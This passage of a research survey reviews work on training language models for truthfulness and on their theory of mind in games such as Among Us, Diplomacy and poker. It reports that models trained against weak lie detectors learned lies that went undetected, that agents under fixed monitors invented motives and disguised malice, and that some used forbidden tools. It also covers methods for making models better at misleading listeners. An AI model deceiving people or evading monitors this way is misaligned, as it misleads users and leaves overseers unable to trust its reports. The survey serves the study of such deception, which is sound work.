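Scoring rules also need someone to know the truth eventually. Peer prediction avoids this by scoring a report on how well it predicts what other people do or say. Ohsawa (2023), in *Truthful Self-Play*, applied this to agents that learn to communicate while training together. If agent $j$ sends signal $z_{ji}$ to agent $i$, who then takes action $a_i$, the signal's score is

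$$\ell_{ij} = \log \pi(a_i \mid z_{ji})$$

A signal that gave the action a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one that gave it 0.3 scores −1.20. The method then subtracts the average score from each, so in a group with these two scores, the senders would get +0.49 and −0.49. These extra rewards add up to zero, so they change the agents' rewards relative to each other but not the group's total.

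Ohsawa tested the method on predator-prey, traffic-junction and StarCraft tasks with up to 20 agents, and reports that it performed best when combined with IC3Net, an existing communication network. The agents were small neural networks that exchanged numerical signals, not sentences.

Applying this to competitive games raises two problems. First, a lie that the listener believes also predicts what the listener will do, so the score seems to work only when listeners have other information that contradicts the lie. Second, the theoretical guarantee concerns the group's total reward, which is always zero in rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker, so maximising it gives nobody a reason to be honest.

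Peer prediction has worked with language models in other settings. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used a 0.135-billion-parameter model to compute a peer-prediction reward for an 8-billion-parameter model that had been maliciously fine-tuned. Training on this reward restored most of the truthfulness the larger model had lost. The method resisted deception better with wider gaps in ability between the models, whereas ordinary language-model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

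### Penalising false beliefs in the listener

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on the listener. Their belief-misalignment score is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

where $\phi$ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's $n$ messages. The double bars mean adding up the errors over all the facts.

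Suppose a house is large but has no garage and no garden, and the buyer starts at 0.5 on all three. The errors add up to 1.5. In two messages, the seller convinces the buyer that there is a garage, raising that belief to 0.9. The total error becomes 1.9, and $M$ is 0.2. But if the same two messages also raise the buyer's belief that the house is large to 0.9, the true statement offsets the lie, so the total error is back to 1.5 and $M$ is zero. Keeping quiet about the garden doesn't raise $M$ either.

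Belief misalignment is nearly the same measure as the speaking reward in Among Us with its sign reversed, so it also doesn't penalise invented evidence that leads to the right answer. Still, it matched people's judgements of deception better than the alternatives did. Its correlation with human ratings of 60 dialogues was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for counting the turns that a judge model called deceptive. The judge model called about 26% of turns deceptive across four tasks: showing a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity, and dividing items in *Deal or No Deal*.

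The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task. KTO, one of the methods in the table, learns from examples marked as good or bad, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The misalignment scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
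| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, low misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO cut misalignment by 77.6% relative to the instruction-tuned model, but task reward fell by about a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice, which seems to understate the loss. Rewarding honesty may not have caused the drop, though, because KTO lowered task reward just as much when task reward was its only target. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues cut misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss of task reward.

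In the table, only the KTO run with both rewards tests the mixed reward, because the PPO run rewarded only low misalignment. It did about as well as KTO trained on low misalignment alone (0.39 and 0.28). The researchers tested the models with the same measure they had trained them on, so some of the improvement could come from learning to score well under the model that estimates the listener's beliefs.

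### BEDA: true facts chosen to mislead

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, restricted what a speaker may say instead of changing its reward. One classifier estimates which facts about the situation are true, and another estimates which of them the listener knows. For what the researchers call an adversarial act, the speaker picks a fact $E$ that satisfies

$$P(E) \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{listener does not know } E) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

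with $\epsilon$ a small number. For a cooperative act, the listener must probably know the fact already. An unmodified language model then writes a message around the chosen fact, so only the classifiers need training.

In the game used to test the adversarial version, a homeowner tries to steer a burglar to the wrong container. With GPT-4.1-nano, the homeowner's success rate rose from 52.7% to 73.3% using the classifier's estimates of the burglar's beliefs, and to 59.3% using randomly chosen beliefs. Across seven models, estimated beliefs beat random ones by about 9.5 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that accurate estimates of a listener's knowledge help a speaker mislead the listener, although, as with Cicero, the designers built in the link from belief to message.

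It also shows that requiring true facts achieves little by itself, since success in this game means deceiving the listener. Even if the chosen fact is true, the language model can add falsehoods around it. In one published game, a watch is in a resin container, and the homeowner tells the burglar that it could still be in the Tupperware.

When two players had to find a friend they have in common, the cooperative version raised GPT-4's success rate from 75.0% to 82.5%. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with it, going from 33.3% to 31.9%.

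### Honesty, or lies that the checker misses

The calculation with $q$ assumed that every lie is equally likely to be caught. Reinforcement learning can break that assumption, because the model tries many lies and the update reinforces the ones that are not caught.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with a detector that reads a model's internal activations. Their labelling scheme gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught lies at random with probability $q$, a lie would earn $2 - 3q$ on average, so honesty would earn more whenever $q$ exceeded one third. But models trained with GRPO learned to write lies that the detector missed, and they became overwhelmingly deceptive when it caught fewer than about 70% of lies.

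Detectors that caught more than 90% of lies usually produced honest models. So did a strong KL penalty, even with a detector that caught about 70%. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers instead of trying new ones, kept deception below 25% for realistic detectors. So training against a detector can produce models that actually lie less, at least as Cundy and Gleave define lying. They count only answers that the earlier context directly contradicts, so an evasive answer would not count as a lie.

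Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained a monitor model alongside the agent to try to keep it able to detect the agent's deception as the agent learns. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and makes specific accusations of deception, quoting evidence from the record. A separate verifier checks that the quoted evidence appears in the record and supports the accusation. The agent's reward is its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the verified deception, and the monitor earns reward for accusations that pass the verifier's check.

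The table shows results for Qwen3-8B in two tasks. In the role-play, the agent has a hidden bad motive or has made a mistake, and a user asks about it. In the shopping task, the agent has access to forbidden tools.

| | Deceptive role-play answers | Shopping success without forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on task reward only | 30.9% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor giving a verdict | 80.1% | 76.6% |
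| Fixed monitor giving evidence | 96.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor that keeps learning | 7.2% | 85.9% |

Under the fixed verdict monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. Agents invented respectable motives, blamed unrelated causes, or admitted a mistake while passing off malice as an accident. The monitor that kept learning prevented most of this, even when it was a weaker model with 3 billion parameters. The role-play rates vary a lot. For Qwen3-4B, the gap between the fixed evidence monitor (22.4%) and the learning one (9.4%) was much smaller.

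With task rewards between 0 and 1, any $\lambda$ above 1 outweighs the gain from deceiving only if the agent always gets caught. Li, Liu and colleagues leave out this condition when they reason that any $\lambda$ above 1 is enough. In their search task, the best verifier setup caught 91% of deceptions, so $\lambda$ would need to be at least 1.1. A version whose verifier didn't reason in writing caught 13%, so $\lambda$ would need to be almost 8, and its agent used the forbidden answers nearly every time.

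These results don't show how a model treats claims that nobody can check. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes a game where a receiver can pay to verify some of a sender's claims, and the sender loses points if a perfect check contradicts one. As the verification rules changed, senders with no special training switched between fabricating checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out. A truthfulness reward could easily teach a model to adapt to the rules in the same way. To find out, researchers could penalise false claims about votes during training, then test the model on claims about private observations that no checker covers. A model that had learned honesty should be more truthful about both.

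### Bluffing, and the games still to try

One objection to rewarding truthfulness is that players are supposed to bluff in some of these games. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call deception intrinsic to games like Werewolf, and a werewolf that always answered truthfully would lose almost immediately. A rock-paper-scissors player that truthfully announced its next move would also lose, so an agent with a large penalty for lying would do best to say nothing.

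Kuhn poker shows how much a ban on bluffing can hurt a player. After a check, the second player's equilibrium strategy is to bet with the King every time and with the Jack one time in three. If a rule forbids betting the Jack, the opponent can safely fold the Queen to every bet. Against the best reply, the second player then goes from winning an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to losing 1/18. A reward for literal truth would not penalize betting the Jack, because a bet is not a statement, but a reward for giving listeners accurate beliefs would.

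One answer is to apply the truthfulness term only to some statements, such as what villagers tell each other or what a player reports to its user outside the game. This works only if models keep the two settings separate. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the model that He and colleagues trained to win social games became more evasive in ordinary conversations.

None of the truthfulness methods above seems to have been tried in Diplomacy, poker or rock-paper-scissors. Taylor and Bergen measured lying in Matching Pennies but did not train any models. Cicero came closest in Diplomacy because it used a truthful subset of its training data, but it had no reward for honesty.

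Diplomacy is probably the best place to start, because software can compare promises with orders. The software would have to distinguish betrayals from badly written orders, which was a problem with Duffy and colleagues' figures. A simple penalty for broken promises would encourage players to promise nothing, and a bonus for each kept promise would encourage empty ones, such as Turkey promising not to attack London on the first turn. Weighting each promise by how much it changes the recipient's plans might avoid both problems. Wongkamjan and colleagues' records of human players' planned orders contain the data needed for this.

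## Whether trained belief-tracking carries over to new tasks

A model that has learned through training to track beliefs should also track them in settings it has never seen. Held-out hidden-role games gave only weak evidence of this, with a gain of perhaps 6 points. Short stories that end in a question about what a character believes are a cleaner test, because researchers can change one detail at a time and each question has a known answer. Known answers also let training reward correct answers directly.

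A shortcut works only while the cue it relies on keeps predicting the answer. For example, a model could always answer with the place where the marble was when Sally left. That answer would still be right if the names, rooms and objects changed, but wrong if Sally watched the move through a window. A model that tracks what Sally has seen should be right in both cases.

A model can do well on a new test without having learned to track beliefs. The test may contain the same shortcut as the training data, or training may have taught the model to read more carefully, which helps with many tasks that don't involve minds. Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *ToM-Synth* that training on structured social data also improved performance in maths, science and logic. The mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found handled photographs and Python lists as well as beliefs. So transfer is better evidence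 that an ability is general than that it is specifically about minds.

### Large gains on nested beliefs

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. Most were in the style of Hi-ToM, a set of computer-generated stories in which five characters come and go while an object moves between containers. Hi-ToM's questions range in difficulty from where the object really is to fourth-order questions, such as where Ana thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks the tangerine is. The training set had no fourth-order questions. The other training questions came from ExploreToM, whose generator searches for stories that are difficult for models. The researchers trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward for the correct answer and a smaller one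 for the right format.

The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version built for long inputs, improved from 40.7% to 84.5% accuracy on Hi-ToM and from 17.8% to 94.5% on a separate set of fourth-order questions. GPT-4o scored 69.0% and 46.2% on the same two tests. Even the smallest model improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on the fourth-order set.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless doubt that these questions require human-like reasoning. After training, the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote much less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its responses by 88% while its Hi-ToM accuracy nearly doubled. Supervised fine-tuning on answers without written reasoning also worked about as well as reinforcement learning, bringing the best model to 86.5% on Hi-ToM and 93.7% on the fourth-order set.

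The larger model's written reasoning contained useful information. GPT-4o-mini answered 30.5% of the fourth-order questions correctly by itself, but 77.3% when its prompt included the larger model's reasoning with the last sentence removed. The 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning raised its accuracy only to 55.8%. This doesn't fully establish that the larger model's reasoning was sound, because the text can reveal the correct container well before the last sentence.

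### Why the deepest questions became the easiest

A second team, Sarangi and Salam (2025), found almost no transfer. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, they trained seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on each possible combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, a set of conversations that characters join and leave. They used 900 training questions from each dataset. The models improved greatly on the datasets they were trained on. On FANToM, for example, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 91.5%.

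On OpenToM, a set of stories kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. Changing the question format was also enough to remove the gain from training. When asked to list everyone in a FANToM conversation who knew some fact or could answer some question, the model trained only on FANToM scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

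On Hi-ToM, a model trained on first- to third-order questions answered 73.3% of first-order questions and 94.2% of fourth-order questions correctly. This is strange because deeper nesting should make a question harder, as it did for the untrained model, which scored 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order ones. Training on fourth-order questions alone reduced first-order accuracy to 35.0%.

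The structure of the stories probably explains this. In a simple version, five characters watch the object together, leave one at a time and never talk. What Ana thinks Ben thinks depends only on what both of them saw, so the answer is where the object was when the first of the two left. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters. If the names are random, the first character to leave is among them four times out of five. A model can therefore answer most such questions by reporting where the object was after the first departure, without working out who thinks what. This shortcut would often give the wrong answer to a first-order question, which names only one character.

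*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that a similar rule works on the real Hi-ToM. The rule is to answer with where the object was when the outermost character in the question left, and it is right on 95% of questions overall and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. Lu and colleagues' 94.5% is therefore much weaker evidence of nested reasoning.

Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, report that some of the trained models sometimes improved on unfamiliar benchmarks, but these improvements appeared unpredictably during training and did not extend to other unfamiliar benchmarks.

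### Training on cleaner questions

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* checked eight datasets before choosing which to train on. A language model proposed simple rules for answering each dataset's questions, and the researchers rejected a dataset if any rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an answer option, gave away the correct answer. Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and the older ToMi failed. These include every dataset used in the two sets of training experiments above.

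OpenToM passed the check, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. In one test, they trained the model only on first-order questions and then gave it second-order ones. In another, they made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". They also tested the model on ToMATO, a set of conversations that had passed the same check.

| | OpenToM | Second-order, after first-order training | OpenToM with reversed answers | ToMATO |
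|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4% | 45.7% | 46.0% | 67.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 83.1% | 65.3% | 66.0% | 56.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 70.4% |

The model that learned to reason before answering did best throughout. Its accuracy fell by 8 points after the edits, compared with 17 for supervised fine-tuning, so it was probably relying more on the details that determine the answer. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached 78.7% on OpenToM, below supervised fine-tuning. The main comparison doesn't include supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning was necessary or whether any practice at reasoning would have worked.

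Most of this is transfer between OpenToM stories. The gain on ToMATO was only 2.9 points. Accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% to 71.0%, but ExploreToM had failed the check for shortcuts, so that gain is harder to interpret.

### What explains the disagreement

Model size explains little of the difference between the two later studies, because both used the same 7-billion-parameter model. Even a 3-billion-parameter model trained on OpenToM improved from 40.6% to 83.0% on new questions from that dataset. Written reasoning can't be the whole explanation either, since Sarangi and Salam's models also reasoned before answering.

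Whether trained belief-tracking carries over to new tasks probably depends most on the training data. The two studies got similar results when they ran nearly the same experiment. Training on ExploreToM lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM from 44.4% to 37.1% in Sarangi and Salam's study, and from 43.6% to 35.3% in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*.

The choice of test explains much of Lu and colleagues' more favourable result. Their best model improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi without training on it, but ToMi is a weak test of transfer because its stories closely resemble Hi-ToM's. In both, characters enter a room, move an object and leave. ToMi also failed the check for shortcuts. OpenToM's longer narratives are a harder test.

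Clean data and written reasoning therefore seem to help, but a gain of 2.9 points on ToMATO is weak evidence of a general ability. Training on ToMATO and testing on OpenToM would be informative because Sarangi and Salam's models did not improve on OpenToM.

### Giving hints that only a partner understands

The studies described so far tested models only with questions. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game to test whether models can also act on what others know. Alice and Bob share four numbered secret words, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a code such as 2-3-4 and gives one hint per digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, then try to guess the code. Eve doesn't know the secret words, but she sees every earlier hint and code. Alice and Bob lose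 after two wrong guesses by Bob or two correct ones by Eve, and they win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore has to consider what each listener can work out.

Programs that share a convention can play well together without tracking beliefs. One pair of simple programs chose and interpreted hints using numerical measures of how similar words are. They did better together than any of the language-model teams in the main comparison, but lost all ten games when they received hints from human players. Even two similar programs can rank words differently. One ranked "oil" as the 50th closest word to "fire", while the other did not place it in the top 1,000.

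Human partners won 40% of the same ten games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17%, and no other model won more than 7%. The comparison favoured people, because the models had to interpret recorded hints that Alice had written for a human Bob. All of these models are also far behind current ones.

Lupu and colleagues then asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. All but Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly on nearly every turn, although she did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve can only pick one of 24 codes at random. A reminder that Eve didn't know the secret words made no real difference. The models also didn't act on these predictions, which would have led them to choose different hints.

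Another test produced scores of 10% or less, but these are less informative. A model playing Eve first guessed the secret words. A separate prompt then revealed the real words and asked what a second eavesdropper would have thought they were. To pass the strict version, the model had to reproduce its own earlier wrong guess without seeing it. Many wrong guesses can be equally reasonable, so a player could understand Eve's ignorance and still fail. Most models passed the lenient version, which accepted any answer except the real words.

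Lupu and colleagues also tested whether training on belief questions helps a model play, using ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on theory-of-mind data. Over the ten human games, it intercepted an average of 4.0 codes as Eve, compared with 6.3 for the original model. As Bob, it lasted 2.5 turns per game, compared with 3.0 for the original, and both lost every game. The difference in interceptions could easily be noise, since it comes from three runs that varied a lot.

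The training showed no sign of helping, but this was a poor test of whether better training could. ExploreToM is one of the datasets with shortcuts, and fine-tuning can damage other abilities; Lu and colleagues' supervised models scored close to zero on maths problems afterwards. The opposite experiment would be to train a model on games and test it on belief questions without shortcuts. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues tested their poker-trained models mainly on maths and general reasoning, so their results don't establish whether training on games improves belief-tracking.

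### Creating beliefs by moving people and objects

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne test. The player has to give a character a belief by controlling what the character sees. For example, to make Olivia believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception, the player can bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Slater and colleagues call this ability non-conversational planning theory of mind (NCP-ToM).

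The researchers gave 600 such tasks to six models without special training and to 40 people. Some tasks required only true beliefs, and the others included at least one false belief. They also turned each task into a story with questions about the same beliefs. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table leaves out Claude 3 Haiku, whose results were similar to Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

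| | Creating true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Questions about the false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | – |

The four stronger models did about equally well on the questions but very differently when they had to act, so the question scores gave no reason to expect that GPT-5 would be the best at creating false beliefs. GPT-5's failures on the questions also barely predicted its failures in action. It failed the question version of 102 false-belief tasks but completed 74 of them by acting.

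GPT-5 was the only model to do clearly better than people at this. The participants were online workers who passed two simple practice tasks and then got one attempt at each task. They used a drag-and-drop display because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. Experts with more practice might have matched GPT-5.

Slater and colleagues see the better results on true beliefs as a positive signal for alignment. But the gap between true and false beliefs was only 8 points for GPT-5, compared with 35 for people, and it reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than a model's willingness to deceive. Everyone starts in the same room and notices what happens there, so a player can often create a true belief by letting a character watch. To create a false belief, the player must get the character out at the right moment. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 86% on true-belief tasks and 0% on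 false-belief tasks, which suggests that the true-belief tasks required very little planning around what others know.

Even the false-belief tasks may have a simple solution. The characters always obey and believe exactly what they see, so many goals can be met by showing a character an object, sending the character away, and then moving the object. This strategy still depends on a correct account of how seeing leads to believing. Researchers could test whether GPT-5 can apply that account more flexibly by adding characters who refuse to leave or who become suspicious when sent away.

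### Predicting a partner or adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they only ask questions. We usually assume that people will use their predictions of a partner's behaviour, but the rock-paper-scissors results showed that language models may not. Riemer and colleagues therefore score a player by the points it loses compared with the best response to its actual partner:

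$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^* - r_t)$$

Here $r_t^*$ is the reward in round $t$ under the best response, and $r_t$ is the reward the player earned. The scores in Slater and colleagues' table support the argument, since good answers did not guarantee good actions. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that better scores on static benchmarks do not always lead to better live interactions with people.

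A model can also play better than its stated predictions would allow. In rock-paper-scissors, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.07 points per round against opponents that repeated one move, though it predicted their moves correctly only 64% of the time. It would have lost 0.54 points per round if it had played the best response to its own predictions, so something better than those predictions was evidently guiding its moves. But its ability to adapt was narrow, since it lost 0.91 points per round against a partner that reacted to previous moves.

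Riemer and colleagues accept the argument that AI agents should aim for equilibrium play instead of adapting to particular partners, but only in closed systems where every agent is an AI. They point out that equilibrium play wastes opportunities with people and other imperfect partners. They also concede that people may not want an AI opponent to be good at exploiting them.

Their own experiments suggest a more serious objection, that adaptation scores measure much more than theory of mind. Llama-3 70B still lost 0.24 points per round when its prompt included the opponent's next move. Choosing paper when you know the opponent will play rock requires no insight into another mind, so at least part of the model's poor performance had another cause. A good score doesn't require such insight either, since a simple program that learned which moves to play from its own rewards lost only 0.08 points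 per round.

That program adapts well, which is all Riemer and colleagues require, but it doesn't attribute beliefs, desires or intentions to anyone. A more useful test would pair the model with partners whose moves depend on what they have seen, then change what they see without changing their past moves. Repeating what had worked before would no longer be enough, and a model that predicted the partner correctly would still have to act on its prediction.

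## What models believe during play, and whether they act on it

To test whether a model acts on its beliefs, researchers first need to know what it believes. They can ask the model, read its private reasoning, or train a probe (a small classifier that reads information from the model's internal activations). These methods can produce different results for the same model at the same moment.

### Asking, reading and probing

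Asking a model what it believes is the simplest method, but the format of the question can change the answer. In GameTalk, the rival had to state its probabilities without the private reasoning it used during play, and its stated probabilities didn't always match its moves. A player that is deceiving the other players may also give the researcher the same false story.

Private reasoning contains more detail, but a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models explained each poker decision just before making it, and language models audited the explanations. The auditors judged 31% of the explanations given before any shared cards appeared to be likely rationalisations, and 61–65% of those given afterwards. This may mean that models invent more reasons in complicated positions. But the auditors also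 had to mark down explanations that were wrong about the strength of the hand, so an agent that really did call because it overrated its cards could count as unfaithful.

Researchers train a probe on the model's activations from many games, together with the correct answers, so it doesn't rely on what the model writes. But the probe may compute something the model never did. If the activations contain the opponent's past moves, for example, a probe can learn to count them and output how often the opponent plays each one. Even if the model has computed these frequencies, it may not use them.

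### Deceiving and winning in Among Us

The largest of these studies measures beliefs by asking the models about them. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, presents AmongUs-X, a benchmark covering 8,718 games of a text version of Among Us. The players are 21 models from seven families, none of them specially trained. Each game has four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. At every meeting, the software asks each living player how likely each other player is to be an impostor, once before anyone speaks and once just before the vote.

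An impostor can win by fooling the crew, by killing quickly when nobody is watching, or by hiding until time runs out. Win rates don't distinguish between these strategies, so AmongUs-X has eight measures, most of which don't depend on who won.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | How close a player's beliefs are to the true roles |
| Deceptive efficacy | How far crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting |
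| Social influence | How far the group's voting intentions shift |
| Belief volatility | How far one player's beliefs shift |
| Consensus | Whether teammates plan to vote for the same player |
| Alibi grounding | Whether the rooms a player claims to have visited match the record |
| Coordination | Whether teammates spread out over the map and back up each other's claims |
| Progress and survival | Tasks finished or crewmates killed, combined with time survived |

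Deceptive efficacy is the average fall in suspicion,

$$\Delta S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(b_j^{\text{before}} - b_j^{\text{after}}\right)$$

where $b_j$ is the probability that crewmate $j$ gives to the impostor being guilty. If three crewmates start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and end at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is −0.1.

In games against copies of themselves, all 21 models had a negative average score, between −0.167 and −0.005. Crewmates left meetings more suspicious of the impostors than before, yet the impostors still won about 26% of games. Crewmates won 92–94% of games against one impostor and 46–65% against two.

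In games between different models, a model's impostor rating, which depends only on wins, had a correlation of only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy (95% interval −0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.47 for progress and survival. Crewmates' ratings correlated much more strongly with detection accuracy (0.81) and consensus (0.83). Larger open models were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving the crew.

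The weak correlation with winning supports part of Mirakhor's conclusion that impostors win without successfully deceiving anyone, but the negative scores don't show that the impostors' lies failed. For example, a witness's report might raise the crew's suspicion from 0.2 to 0.8 if the impostor offered no defence. If the impostor's defence keeps suspicion at 0.4, it has deceived the crew quite well, but it scores −0.2 because suspicion still rose.

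In fact, a skilled liar should expect a negative score if the listeners are well calibrated, meaning that the players to whom they give a probability of 0.7 turn out to be guilty 70% of the time. Write $b$ for a listener's belief before the meeting and $b'$ for the belief afterwards. Calibration makes the average of $b'$ equal to $b$, and it makes a player with belief $b'$ guilty in a fraction $b'$ of cases. Averaging over only the guilty cases gives

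$$\mathbb{E}[b' \mid \text{guilty}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[b'^2]}{b} \ge b$$

because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. Calibrated listeners therefore become more suspicious of guilty players on average, or at best stay where they were, whatever those players say. A fairer measure would replay each meeting with the impostor's messages replaced by neutral ones and compare the crew's suspicion at the end.

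The software also handled much of the impostors' deception. After a kill, it chose a room for the impostor's alibi, and before each meeting it offered three cover stories. It rejected messages in which impostors gave themselves away. With this check, 54.6% of impostors' messages contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. The software added a "LIE DETECTED" note to listeners' prompts when its records contradicted a claim. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether models can devise or detect deceptions unaided.

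Mirakhor reports that the models' stated beliefs were almost perfectly calibrated in games between different models, but the data behind this look wrong. For most of the open models, only about 2% of the players they assessed were impostors, when the rules of the game would make it at least 20%. In games between copies of the same model, where the share of impostors is realistic, stated probabilities were off by 2 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

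The open models were also asked whether each player was the impostor, and the software compared the probabilities they assigned to the words "Yes" and "No". These answers were off by 20 to 42 points. Mirakhor attributes this to small samples, but each model made thousands of predictions, so chance can't explain errors that large. The question's format evidently matters a great deal.

### Beliefs that probes find and players don't report

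*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares asking models about their beliefs with probing their activations for those beliefs. It tests three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game.

- **Matrix games.** Two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
- **Generalised Kuhn poker.** Three players hold one card each from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
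- **The Chameleon.** Four players each give a one-word clue about a secret word that one of them doesn't know.

The researchers tried to recover five hidden facts: the opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card, the secret word and the Chameleon's identity. For four of the five, a probe reading the activations just before the model moved was more accurate than the model's own answer. The researchers call the difference between the truth and the model's belief the observation-belief gap, and argue that models' internal beliefs are much more accurate than the ones they report.

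That comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on correct answers and the models were not. The model's stated answer was more accurate only for the secret word, where the researchers had no trained probe and instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word. Some of the probes' advantage elsewhere may therefore come from their training. A probe trained on the text of the game alone would be a useful control.

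Internal beliefs were also less accurate when they required several steps of inference. In one test, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, such as one that plays A 28% of the time and another that plays it 63%. For the larger models, probes identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. This looks like a real weakness, because knowing the color of each round can make the types easier to tell apart. In the published example, one type plays A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%.

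In the hardest version, the prompt gave only the two types' payoffs, and the model had to work out how each would play in equilibrium. Accuracy was no better and was sometimes close to guessing. But this version may be harder even for an ideal observer. Solving the published example shows that the two types would play A about 51% and 70% of the time. After 15 rounds, an ideal observer would identify the right type 78% of the time, compared with 92% in the 28%-and-63% example.

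The researchers also tested whether beliefs changed by the right amount after each move. By Bayes' rule, an opponent's move $a$ should change the log odds between types 1 and 2 by

$$\log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}$$

where $\pi_1(a)$ and $\pi_2(a)$ are the probabilities that each type plays $a$. In the first example, seeing an A should shift the log odds by 0.81 towards the second type. Early in a game, the changes in internal beliefs followed this rule better than the changes in stated beliefs did. Their correlation with the ideal changes then fell to less than half its starting value, by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two games. Later updates also tended to be too small, so the models increasingly underreacted to new evidence.

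### Whether internal beliefs change actions

A probe can detect a belief, but testing whether the model uses it requires changing the belief. The researchers did this by steering, which meant adding the probe's learned direction to the model's activations. For example, they pushed a model towards believing that an opponent held a higher card and compared its choices with those it made when the opponent really had one.

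In the matrix games, steering brought the model's play closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Steering gpt-oss in poker did no better than chance. The researchers call this weak link between beliefs and actions the belief-action gap.

The effect may also have been weak because the direction a probe uses to read a belief is not the one the model uses to choose a move. Another possible reason is that poker opponents bet differently when they hold a high card, so the target play was partly a response to bets that steering did not change.

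Many of the matrix games may also have been poor tests. The researchers drew payoffs at random, and when payoffs are random and independent, half of all games have one option that is better whatever the opponent does. In their published example, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so a sensible player picks B without thinking about the opponent. If the steering test used the same kind of games, changing the model's belief should often not have changed its choice.

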